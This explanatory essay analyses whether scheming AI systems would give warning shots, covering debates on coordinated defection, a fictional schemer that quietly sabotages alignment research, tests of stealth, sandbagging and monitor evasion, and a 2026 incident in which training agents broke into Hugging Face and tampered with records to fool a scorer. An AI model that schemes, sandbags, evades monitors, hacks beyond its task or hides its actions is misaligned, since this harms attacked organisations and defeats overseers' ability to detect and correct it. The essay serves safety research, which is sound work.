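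Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI development, supported this with the history of military aircraft. Almost every fighter in the First World War was a cloth-covered biplane, and almost every fighter in the Second was a metal monoplane. The differences between the Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero mattered a great deal to their pilots but were small compared with the range of possible flying machines. Another participant pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs because nobody knew which would work, and both worked.

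This is why Hubinger thought that deceptive systems could wait and then defect together, too thoroughly for people to recover. Schemers with different aims can't wait as patiently, because another might act first or developers might switch to a system with a different aim. Schemers that share an aim can wait, because any of them can achieve it for the rest. In the model, $s$ is close to 1 for these schemers.

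Shah accepted that the systems would use similar algorithms, but he thought that further training for different tasks would strongly affect their aims. Hubinger thought that this training would matter less as systems became more general. In his view, a system that can already do every task needs only to learn which one its user wants, and learning that does not change its underlying aims.

Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about whether similarity among AI systems makes particular kinds of warning less likely. Shah listed two: a misaligned AI that is too incompetent to carry out a deceptive plan, and a competent one that expects to be replaced and tries a plan it knows will probably fail. He thought similarity made neither less likely. Hubinger thought it made both less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle and a system's replacement would probably have similar goals.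 Hubinger is right about the second kind if replacements do tend to have similar goals. He is less convincing about the first, because copies of a system can share a bad plan as easily as a good one.

People disagree about $s$ because they disagree about where misaligned aims come from. Hubinger thought that training systematically produces certain simple substitutes for what developers want, so separate training runs would tend to go wrong in the same way. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* takes nearly the opposite view. If many goals are compatible with good performance, and training in effect picks one at random, two misaligned AIs are unlikely to end up with the same one. Many might also care mainly about themselves, in which case a successor's victory would be worth nothing to them.

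Redwood Research considers two other ways a schemer could gain from a successor. The successor might reward the schemer for its help, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand. Or the schemer might influence the successor's training so that it ends up with the schemer's aims. *Preparing for a warning shot* acknowledges that a model confident of doing this might choose it over a clumsy attempt to seize power. Redwood is sceptical, since the schemer would have to succeed where its developers had failed, in secret and with less feedback.

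Nobody has settled which view of misaligned aims is right, but Hubinger's economic arguments are much stronger for systems running at the same time than for successive generations. Copies of one model share whatever aims it has, which helps them coordinate, and in the July break-in agents running mainly on one model worked together on a large scale. But $s$ depends on next year's model, and a schemer can't infer from its copies' aims whether that model will share them.

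Developers have some control over whether a weak schemer acts or waits. Redwood suggests changing major parts of training, such as the data, between successive models, so that they are less likely to share misaligned aims. Schemers would then be less willing to rely on their successors and have more reason to act early, so a developer who did this should be ready to catch more attempts.

Similarity affects $p_1$ as well as $s$. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, distinguishes an AI that could take over alone from a set of AIs that could take over only by coordinating. A member of such a set has almost no chance unless the others join in, and copies of one model can predict one another fairly well. titotal instead expects thousands of AIs trained in different ways, some of them irrational. Even if nine in ten were ideal strategists, the remaining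 tenth could make it too risky for the others to trust anyone, and each conspirator could gain a lot by betraying the rest.

### Knowing one's own strength

Kokotajlo made a separate argument that doesn't rely on similarity. He distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one can currently take over. If all three improve gradually but the ability to take over matures last, the first attempt will probably succeed, because no AI will try until it can tell that it is likely to win.

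His analogy was a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The captain probably won't see a small, failed mutiny before the real one. The mutineers keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough, and enough of the crew know that the others feel the same way. The crew's skill and disloyalty don't change suddenly, but the captain still gets no warning. For failed takeovers, the mutiny is a good counterexample to Shah's view that an absence of warnings would probably imply a sudden jump in ability.

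The argument depends on its assumption about the order in which an AI's abilities develop, and the ability to judge its own strength is the one most likely to lag. A sailor considering mutiny can judge his shipmates by talking to them, but an AI estimating its chances against humanity has to predict how governments, companies and other AIs would react to something that has never happened. titotal points out that it couldn't learn many of the answers without experiments that might expose it.

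An AI could wait without knowing its strength precisely. It would only need to know that it was uncertain and that its odds were improving. A moderately sensible system might manage this long before it could plan a takeover. The systems most likely to get this wrong are those that reason well about the world but badly about their own future. Such systems are possible because developers train AI hard on practical tasks but give it little practice at weighing its present goals against what it might want after more training.

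### Deceiving for smaller ends

Shah replied that failed takeovers are the wrong thing to look for, and that smaller deceptions, such as an AI talking a chief executive out of the company's money, are much more likely. Kokotajlo answered that the executive would try to get the money back and would at least have the system shut down, ending any larger plans it had. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that used the money to run a copy of itself in North Korea, or one that wanted something it could get before anyone noticed.

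An extension of the model shows who would take the risk. Let $v$ be the value of the smaller prize as a fraction of the value of taking control, and let $q$ be the chance of getting it. Let $r$ be the chance that the theft leads to discovery and ruins the later attempt. Stealing is worthwhile when

$$q\,v > r\,s\,p_2$$

Suppose a schemer can carry out a theft that is sure to succeed but has a 50% chance of exposing it, which would rule out a later attempt to take control of the world. If it doesn't steal, it has an 80% chance of surviving to make that attempt, which would have a 50% chance of success. It will then steal only if the prize is worth more than a fifth of what control of the world is worth to it, and hardly any sum of money would be. If its chance of surviving is 2%, the threshold falls to half a percent. A system that wants something small and immediate has no larger plan to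 protect, so it has little reason to hold back.

Ambitious, patient schemers with good prospects will therefore avoid small misdeeds as well as large ones, and the systems that embezzle will mostly have short-term aims or poor prospects. Shah's estimates fit this, since he gave a 90% chance to crimes such as embezzlement and only 20% to a failed takeover. He and Kokotajlo also disagreed less than it seemed. Kokotajlo said he would expect small deceptions by default if AI developed slowly, in many places and with varied systems, but he thought it probably would not develop that way.

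If people catch an AI embezzling, they will learn that their training methods can produce an AI that steals, and they will presumably look harder at other AIs. Shah thought this would make people much more careful, while Kokotajlo expected only a moderate increase in caution. Either way, people still wouldn't know how many other AIs were scheming but behaving well while they waited.

### A schemer that sabotages quietly

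A fictional vignette from Redwood Research describes how a patient schemer might behave. The story is set in March 2028, when an AI called CoCo-Q has fully automated software engineering at a leading company. CoCo-Q is misaligned and wants to seize power, but it knows it has no reasonable chance of overpowering even the company, which doesn't fully trust it and takes precautions.

In one scenario, a misaligned model does what people ask most of the time. Occasionally it subtly sabotages their work, mainly in research on interpreting and aligning AI systems, where results are hard to check. It does this to stop people from developing tools that could expose it or change its goals. It finds several security holes in its data centre but never attempts a takeover, because none of them leads to a plan good enough to justify the risk of discovery. The company's leaders and the government see no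 major incident and reject calls to slow down. In December the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

The sabotage is a middle course between acting and waiting. It carries little risk and makes a later attempt more likely to succeed by keeping the overseers' tools weak, so a schemer with this option has less reason to risk acting early. The window still exists in the vignette, since CoCo-Q couldn't have hidden a real attempt to seize the company, but nobody learns anything from it. Vignettes aren't evidence, and this one assumes that CoCo-Q is highly strategic and good enough at subtle sabotage that nobody catches it. A clumsier saboteur would produce the kind of warning that the company lacked.

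Redwood calls a misaligned AI "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, including through a successor that it has aligned with itself. Unless later AIs happen to share its aims, such a system has poor prospects whether it acts or waits. That makes it sensitive to small changes in either option, and also open to a deal with people, which is Redwood's main subject.

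In the central example, the company promises a donation to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. In return, the AI stops its sabotage, reveals the security holes it knows about, and shows that it is misaligned, for instance by demonstrating that it can reason covertly. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Suppose the offer is worth 4% of what control would be worth to the AI, and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their word. The deal is worth 2% to the AI, more than a 1% chance of control.

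Redwood regards trust as the main difficulty in making deals with AIs. AIs can't sign enforceable contracts, and an AI that enters negotiations risks revealing that it is scheming, while people risk much less. A schemer with good prospects would also ignore any ordinary offer. But if a deal worked, people would get a warning from a system that would otherwise never have given one.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

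In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that superintelligences "don't give warning shots". They argue that an AI able to become superintelligent and kill everyone isn't the kind that blunders and gets shut down at the last second. Any disaster clear enough to serve as a warning would therefore almost certainly come from a much dumber AI. They recommend responding to the warnings people already have rather than waiting for a clearer one.

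The claim about superintelligence is nearly true by definition, because a system that is sure to win makes no failed attempts that people could notice. The claim is compatible with plenty of warnings from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt whether good behaviour in weaker systems, or a successful repair after a failure, carries over to stronger ones. They compare testing weaker systems to making your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of your town to see whether he would abuse real power over the country. The townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. An AI that couldn't win is in a similar position, so testing it doesn't show what it would do if it could win.

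In an online debate about the book, one critic replied that there will be many generations of Bobs, with real and growing responsibilities. He said AIs, which already do short coding tasks, will go on to do the work of interns, then junior staff, then managers of other AIs. For no warning to appear, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He found this very unlikely and expected increasingly large, visible failures. He thought that if things ended badly, it would be because people had many chances and missed them all.

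Like Goertzel's web-of-lies argument, this point is weaker against a schemer that does nothing because it has concluded it can't win yet. Such a system may go for long periods without thinking about what it is hiding.

Another participant in the debate worried about the failures that people do see. In his account, a company notices a problem but doesn't invest enough to solve it. When the problem starts to hurt the product, the company applies a fix that makes it rarer without removing the cause. The remaining cases are harder to detect, and the company then builds a more capable model and repeats the process. Early warnings could then make matters worse by teaching developers to remove only the visible cases. Whether that happens depends on how developers respond, and the critic himself accepted that people might explain the failures away.

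There is also a stage when an AI has some chance of winning but isn't certain to. People sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares's book grant that an AI with a 10% chance might try anyway because it expects stronger rivals soon. The book's argument doesn't rule this out, and the choice between acting and waiting matters most at this stage.

### What silence proves

If nobody has seen a system scheme, how reassuring should that be? Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is misaligned, and that an aligned system would never raise an alarm. Let $d$ be the chance that people would have noticed something by now if the system were misaligned. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent system is misaligned is

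$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d) + 0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

If people would notice 90% of misaligned systems, noticing nothing lowers the probability that a system is misaligned from 50% to about 9%. If they would notice only 20%, the probability falls only to about 44%.

A misaligned system is noticed only if it acts and people catch it, so $d$ is the chance that it acts multiplied by the chance that people catch it if it does. If only one misaligned system in five would act while weak, perfect monitoring still leaves the probability at 44%. A quiet year can be very reassuring to someone who thinks, like titotal, that a world full of malevolent AIs would produce a long series of botched attacks, but it should hardly change the mind of someone who expects systems like CoCo-Q.

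Better monitoring doesn't always make silence more informative, because a strategic system takes the monitoring into account. Suppose a company raises its chance of catching misbehaviour from 50% to 95%, and the share of misaligned systems willing to act falls from 60% to 20% in response. The company has prevented a lot of harm, but $d$, the chance that a misaligned system acts and is caught, has fallen from 30% to 19%. If the probability of misalignment starts at 50%, silence now lowers it to about 45%, compared with 41% before.

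A run of well-behaved models can be weak evidence that a developer's models are aligned. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's methods make all of its models misaligned, and otherwise they make none misaligned. Suppose also that each misaligned model has a 20% chance of giving itself away. If the models decide independently, ten well-behaved models in a row lower the probability of misalignment to about 10%. If they all reason alike, as Hubinger expected, they all wait or all act. The first well-behaved model then lowers the probability to 44%, and the next nine don't change it.

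## What today's models can do and what they can hide

Developers can test a model's abilities without waiting for it to misbehave. They can instruct it to attack a practice network, or to sabotage a project without alerting a monitor, and see how well it does. These tests measure what the model can do, whatever its own aims. Ability also determines when the window opens and closes, since it opens when models can do serious harm and closes when they can hide it.

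### A practice attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from the first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026 AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps and no complete run. In May AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second network,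 "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time. But the Cooling Tower result also suggests a real improvement. AISI limited how much text each run could process, and expects a higher limit would have raised the scores.

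The conditions were easy in other ways. AISI told the models what to do and gave them access to the network, which nobody was defending, and the models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

An attack on an undefended network needs no stealth, so these results measure the ability to do harm almost separately from the ability to hide it. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, a model that completed them all would have only a 19% chance of going unnoticed. Against a defended target, a model needs some skill at hiding before it can do much harm, which raises the lower edge of the window towards the upper one. The edges could still be far apart, because a model that evades a company's security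 team may leave a full record with its own developer.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, has a level called "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
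- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

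Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after that data ended. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new test, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test in which security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to go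 from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described in detail cover one browser and one operating system, so the published evidence is weaker for "many" than for "some".

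These tests took place in a laboratory, so they don't show how Astra would fare against people trying to stop it. They also don't show that the released version would carry out such attacks, since OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. The expert tests went nowhere near as far as OpenAI's worst scenarios, which include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a major intrusion into the international financial system. But a model that can break into an up-to-date browser in under two days could do serious harm if it had internet access and a harmful goal.

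### What hiding takes

A system needs several abilities to conceal its behavior. It must recognize what it is and who is watching, and tell a test from real use. It must also act without leaving signs, reason without writing its plan where a monitor will read it, and keep its account consistent if anyone questions it afterwards.

A system can be good at some of these and bad at others, so whether it is caught depends on which ones its overseers check. If a system reasons discreetly but acts carelessly, overseers who read only its reasoning will miss the problem, while those who also read its actions will see it.

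### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two of these abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They wanted to show that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. This is easier than showing that a model has good aims, because it only requires evidence about what the model can do.

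Let $H$ stand for the model being able to cause severe harm by scheming, $S$ for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and $A$ for basic situational awareness. The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

DeepMind argued that a schemer needs both abilities and that the model lacks at least one, so it cannot succeed. Its case for the stealth requirement is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need similar skill. Its evidence that the model lacked the abilities was the model's poor performance on stand-in tasks.

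A schemer needs both stealth and awareness, so the argument can hold despite some error in the tests. Suppose the tests leave a 20% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that it has both is only 4% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 20% if general reasoning ability drives both. DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors over about four months, so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

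*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about one day a week for three months examining the argument. The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its reasoning openly and publishing the tests. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked that ability in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

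The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both companies had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed, but nobody was hiding anything.

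These are good counterexamples to DeepMind's claim, although Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. They are weaker evidence against a window, because both failures were obvious almost at once, and an AI that caused harm in the same way would give people a clear warning. They do suggest that, for a system with broad access, the window opens at a much lower level of capability than tests of hacking skill imply.

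### What the deployment setting can supply

Another objection from Barrett and colleagues bears on the window's upper edge. DeepMind tested a language model, but a company deploys a model together with instructions, stored memory, tools, and software that breaks large jobs into steps. The reviewers divided a deployed system into 11 components, including the people who assign and check the work, and judged that DeepMind's tests covered one component.

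The other components can supply some of the ability that a model lacks. A model that is bad at working out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions and files, and its memory lets it gather clues over many sessions. A model that is bad at planning a stealthy operation may work inside software that splits jobs into small steps, none of which looks alarming to a monitor. The volume of an AI's output also makes close review of each piece less likely. The reviewers concluded that a deployed system could become dangerous at a lower level of ability than DeepMind's tests looked for.

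DeepMind's paper includes no experiments, so its argument is only about what could happen. Four of the 11 components are safety controls, such as monitors and logs, which make hiding harder. Whether deployment raises or lowers the upper edge of the window depends on which components a company has and how well they work, and the paper doesn't describe them in enough detail to tell.

### Astra's reasoning gives less away

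OpenAI's tests of Astra were closer to real working conditions. For some, the company restored its own staff's workspaces and rebuilt internal services in isolation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

OpenAI measured chain-of-thought monitorability by giving Astra tasks and asking a second model questions about what Astra had done. The second model saw only Astra's written reasoning, only its actions, or everything. When it saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. When the two models wrote similar amounts, the gap mostly disappeared, but not in every case. In one health test, information planted by OpenAI changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

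Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions and told them how to write their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), GPT-5.5 obeyed 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. In AISI's own test, Astra followed such instructions 93% of the time and Sol 48%.

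AISI also measured how much the models could do without written reasoning. On competition mathematics, Sol had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, meaning it solved about half the problems that take a skilled human that long. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, though AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. A monitor that reads reasoning cannot catch a plan the model never writes down, so this increase matters at least as much as the improvement in control.

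Astra still seems to have to write out difficult reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard maths problems while working on software. The problems normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If so, it can hide simple misbehaviour much better than misbehaviour that needs a long plan.

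### Actions are harder to hide

OpenAI tried several ways of making Astra misbehave without detection. In one test it ordered Astra to attack a honeypot, which is a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. Ordering Astra to hide the attack lowered the number further. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all the attacks.

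OpenAI had ordered the attack but, in the middle condition, had not told Astra to hide it. So at least in this setting, knowing about the monitor was enough to make Astra more secretive. This goes further than being able to hide on request, but it is still far from choosing to misbehave.

In another set of tests, Astra had ordinary coding work and a secret task, such as disabling a monitoring service. It often got past a monitor that had access only to its reasoning. A monitor that had access to everything, and that OpenAI had tuned to catch nearly any suspicious act, almost never missed the secret task. OpenAI also tested the system it uses in practice, which ranks problems by urgency and pages the security team about the worst. Astra sometimes avoided the top ranking. A saboteur could benefit almost as much from an alert that nobody reads for days as from no alert, so how a company ranks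 alerts affects the detection lag as much as how many it receives.

Astra was sometimes worse than Sol at hiding what it did. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra's attempts to hide them were more obvious, and a monitor that saw only actions caught it more often. In Irregular's smaller exercises, Astra succeeded in every attempt at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but in only 52% of attempts at evasion. The evasion tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't measure the window, but one would expect a model in the window to be better at attacks than at evasion.

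These results suggest that the upper edge of the window depends heavily on what overseers read. Astra may already be past it for overseers who see only its reasoning. For those who also see its actions, Astra is still inside the window for conspicuous acts such as breaking into a server. Subtler acts are harder to detect, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

### Recognising a test

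A scheming model that can tell it is being tested can behave well until the test ends. Apollo Research found that in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but concluded that because of these rates and the short testing period, its results were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

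OpenAI found a lower rate of test awareness in a more realistic test. It took 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff and had Astra and Sol each produce the next part of the work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models, so models can suspect a test when there isn't one.

Astra also received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, 34 compared with 73. OpenAI checked whether test awareness explained the difference by leaving out cases in which either model had said it suspected a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is reasonable evidence that Astra did not behave better only because it suspected a test, but it depends on models writing down their suspicions. Astra writes less than Sol and has more control over what it writes, so the 9.6% figure could be an underestimate,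 and the remaining cases could include some where Astra suspected a test but didn't write that down.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises that were hard to complete and appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly claimed that parts of a real environment were simulated before going out of bounds.

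A schemer needs to recognise real use rather than tests, because people will catch it if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity, and it will waste its chance if it makes the opposite mistake. Apollo's figures measure how often Astra raises the possibility of a test, not how often it is right. A model that suspected a test everywhere would score very highly on that measure and still be unable to tell when it was safe to act.

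### Keeping a story straight

There is much less evidence about whether models can keep up a lie. In one of Apollo's tests, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them. It falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do.

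AISI saw more elaborate, multi-stage deception in the hacking simulations. In some attacks, Astra first invented false identities and made honest contributions to a project to win its developers' trust. But other AI models simulated everything Astra dealt with, and they may be easier to fool than real developers, who can compare notes or ask for a video call.

None of these tests required a model to maintain a deception for weeks against people who kept records and were looking for it. The argument from difficulty should apply most strongly in that case, where Goertzel's web of lies would matter most.

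### When a model can fail on purpose

DeepMind's argument depends on treating a failed test as evidence that a model lacks an ability. But a model may fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that DeepMind had not proved that Gemini wasn't sandbagging.

A model's failure on a test for a dangerous ability is reassuring only if a model with that ability would probably have passed. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that a model has the ability. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, through bad luck, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would fail on purpose without being caught 80% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 44%.

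DeepMind's argument is meant to show that the model would be safe even if it were misaligned. To support that claim, the test has to work on a misaligned model, which has a reason to fail on purpose. Most models probably don't sandbag, so for many other purposes it is fair to treat bad luck as the more realistic cause of failure.

Stealth tests also become less reliable as models approach the upper edge of the window, because a model that is good at hiding can convincingly fail them on purpose. People can trust the failures of models well below that edge, because a model that is bad at hiding will probably also be bad at hiding that it is sandbagging.

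OpenAI has measured how close Astra is to that point. It told Astra and Sol to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

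The multiple-choice result is less alarming than it sounds. A drop of about 16 points on 400 questions is about 64 deliberate errors. If the monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each error, it would almost certainly catch at least one. Even with a 1% chance for each, it would have a 47% chance of catching at least one. But a few true alarms are useful only if the monitor raises very few false ones. The software result gives no similar reason for reassurance. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

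OpenAI had told Astra to sandbag, and it found no sign that Astra hid the sandbagging when told only that someone was monitoring its reasoning. So there is no evidence that Astra has been failing tests on purpose, but developers can no longer rule this out by reading what Astra writes.

Sandbagging affects the evidence about the two edges of the window differently, because a model can fake a failure but not a success. When Mythos Preview completes all 32 steps of a network attack, or Astra gets past a monitor, the model has that ability. But the evidence that Astra cannot hide long reasoning, or cannot get past a monitor that sees everything, consists of failures, so it is good evidence only if Astra was trying.

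## What agents did in 2026 and how they were found out

Real incidents partly avoid the problem of models failing tests on purpose. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without being asked has shown that it can, and how people find out is evidence of how well it hid. Enough of these incidents happened in 2026 to compare them.

### Two months of warning signs

In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI traces the incident back to May 8, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent looked for a way out through Artifactory, a service that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages. It failed, but it left a file there. On May 12 another agent, which needed a database it couldn't reach, reasoned that other agents might have it and left a note on Artifactory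 asking for a copy. From May 13 other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for Artifactory, so they could do this without hacking.

By May 26, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders found that agents in the test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise the next day and fixed the flaws they knew of. OpenAI then moved to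 a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the board, and let the tests resume on July 7.

The agents had a new board running by July 8. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks when the first board existed, so erasing the messages did not remove the habit. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code, but it found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common throughout, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

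A long delay in detecting cheating does extra damage during training. A deployed agent that cheats unnoticed for two months harms its owner during that time, but when an agent in training does the same, the training process also makes the next version more likely to cheat.

### The attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' side of the break-in. The three carried out the METR and Redwood inquiry, spending six days on OpenAI's premises and analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents used the board during the period studied, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

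Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In some tasks the specified flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

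Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So instead of simply submitting the flag, they set out to fool the scorer, with one agent assigning work to hundreds of others. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag they already had.

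Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about this scorer, while OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find the answers. By the investigators' rough count of a sample of 100 agents, about 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. On July 11 agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

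Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. The attack then lost most of its force. Nobody has explained why the agents stopped, though Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The defenders deserve only part of the credit for limiting the damage, which might have been greater with the same detection lag.

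Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and they kept going. On July 19 some of them broke into OpenAI's cloud systems, and a monitoring tool picked up the unusual activity. While cleaning up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them, and that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on July 21. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack without this lucky discovery.

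### What the agents hid, and from whom

The agents worked hard to hide things from the scorer they imagined. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, or about 50% by a looser count. These efforts led to the crude disguised commands in about 7% of transcripts.

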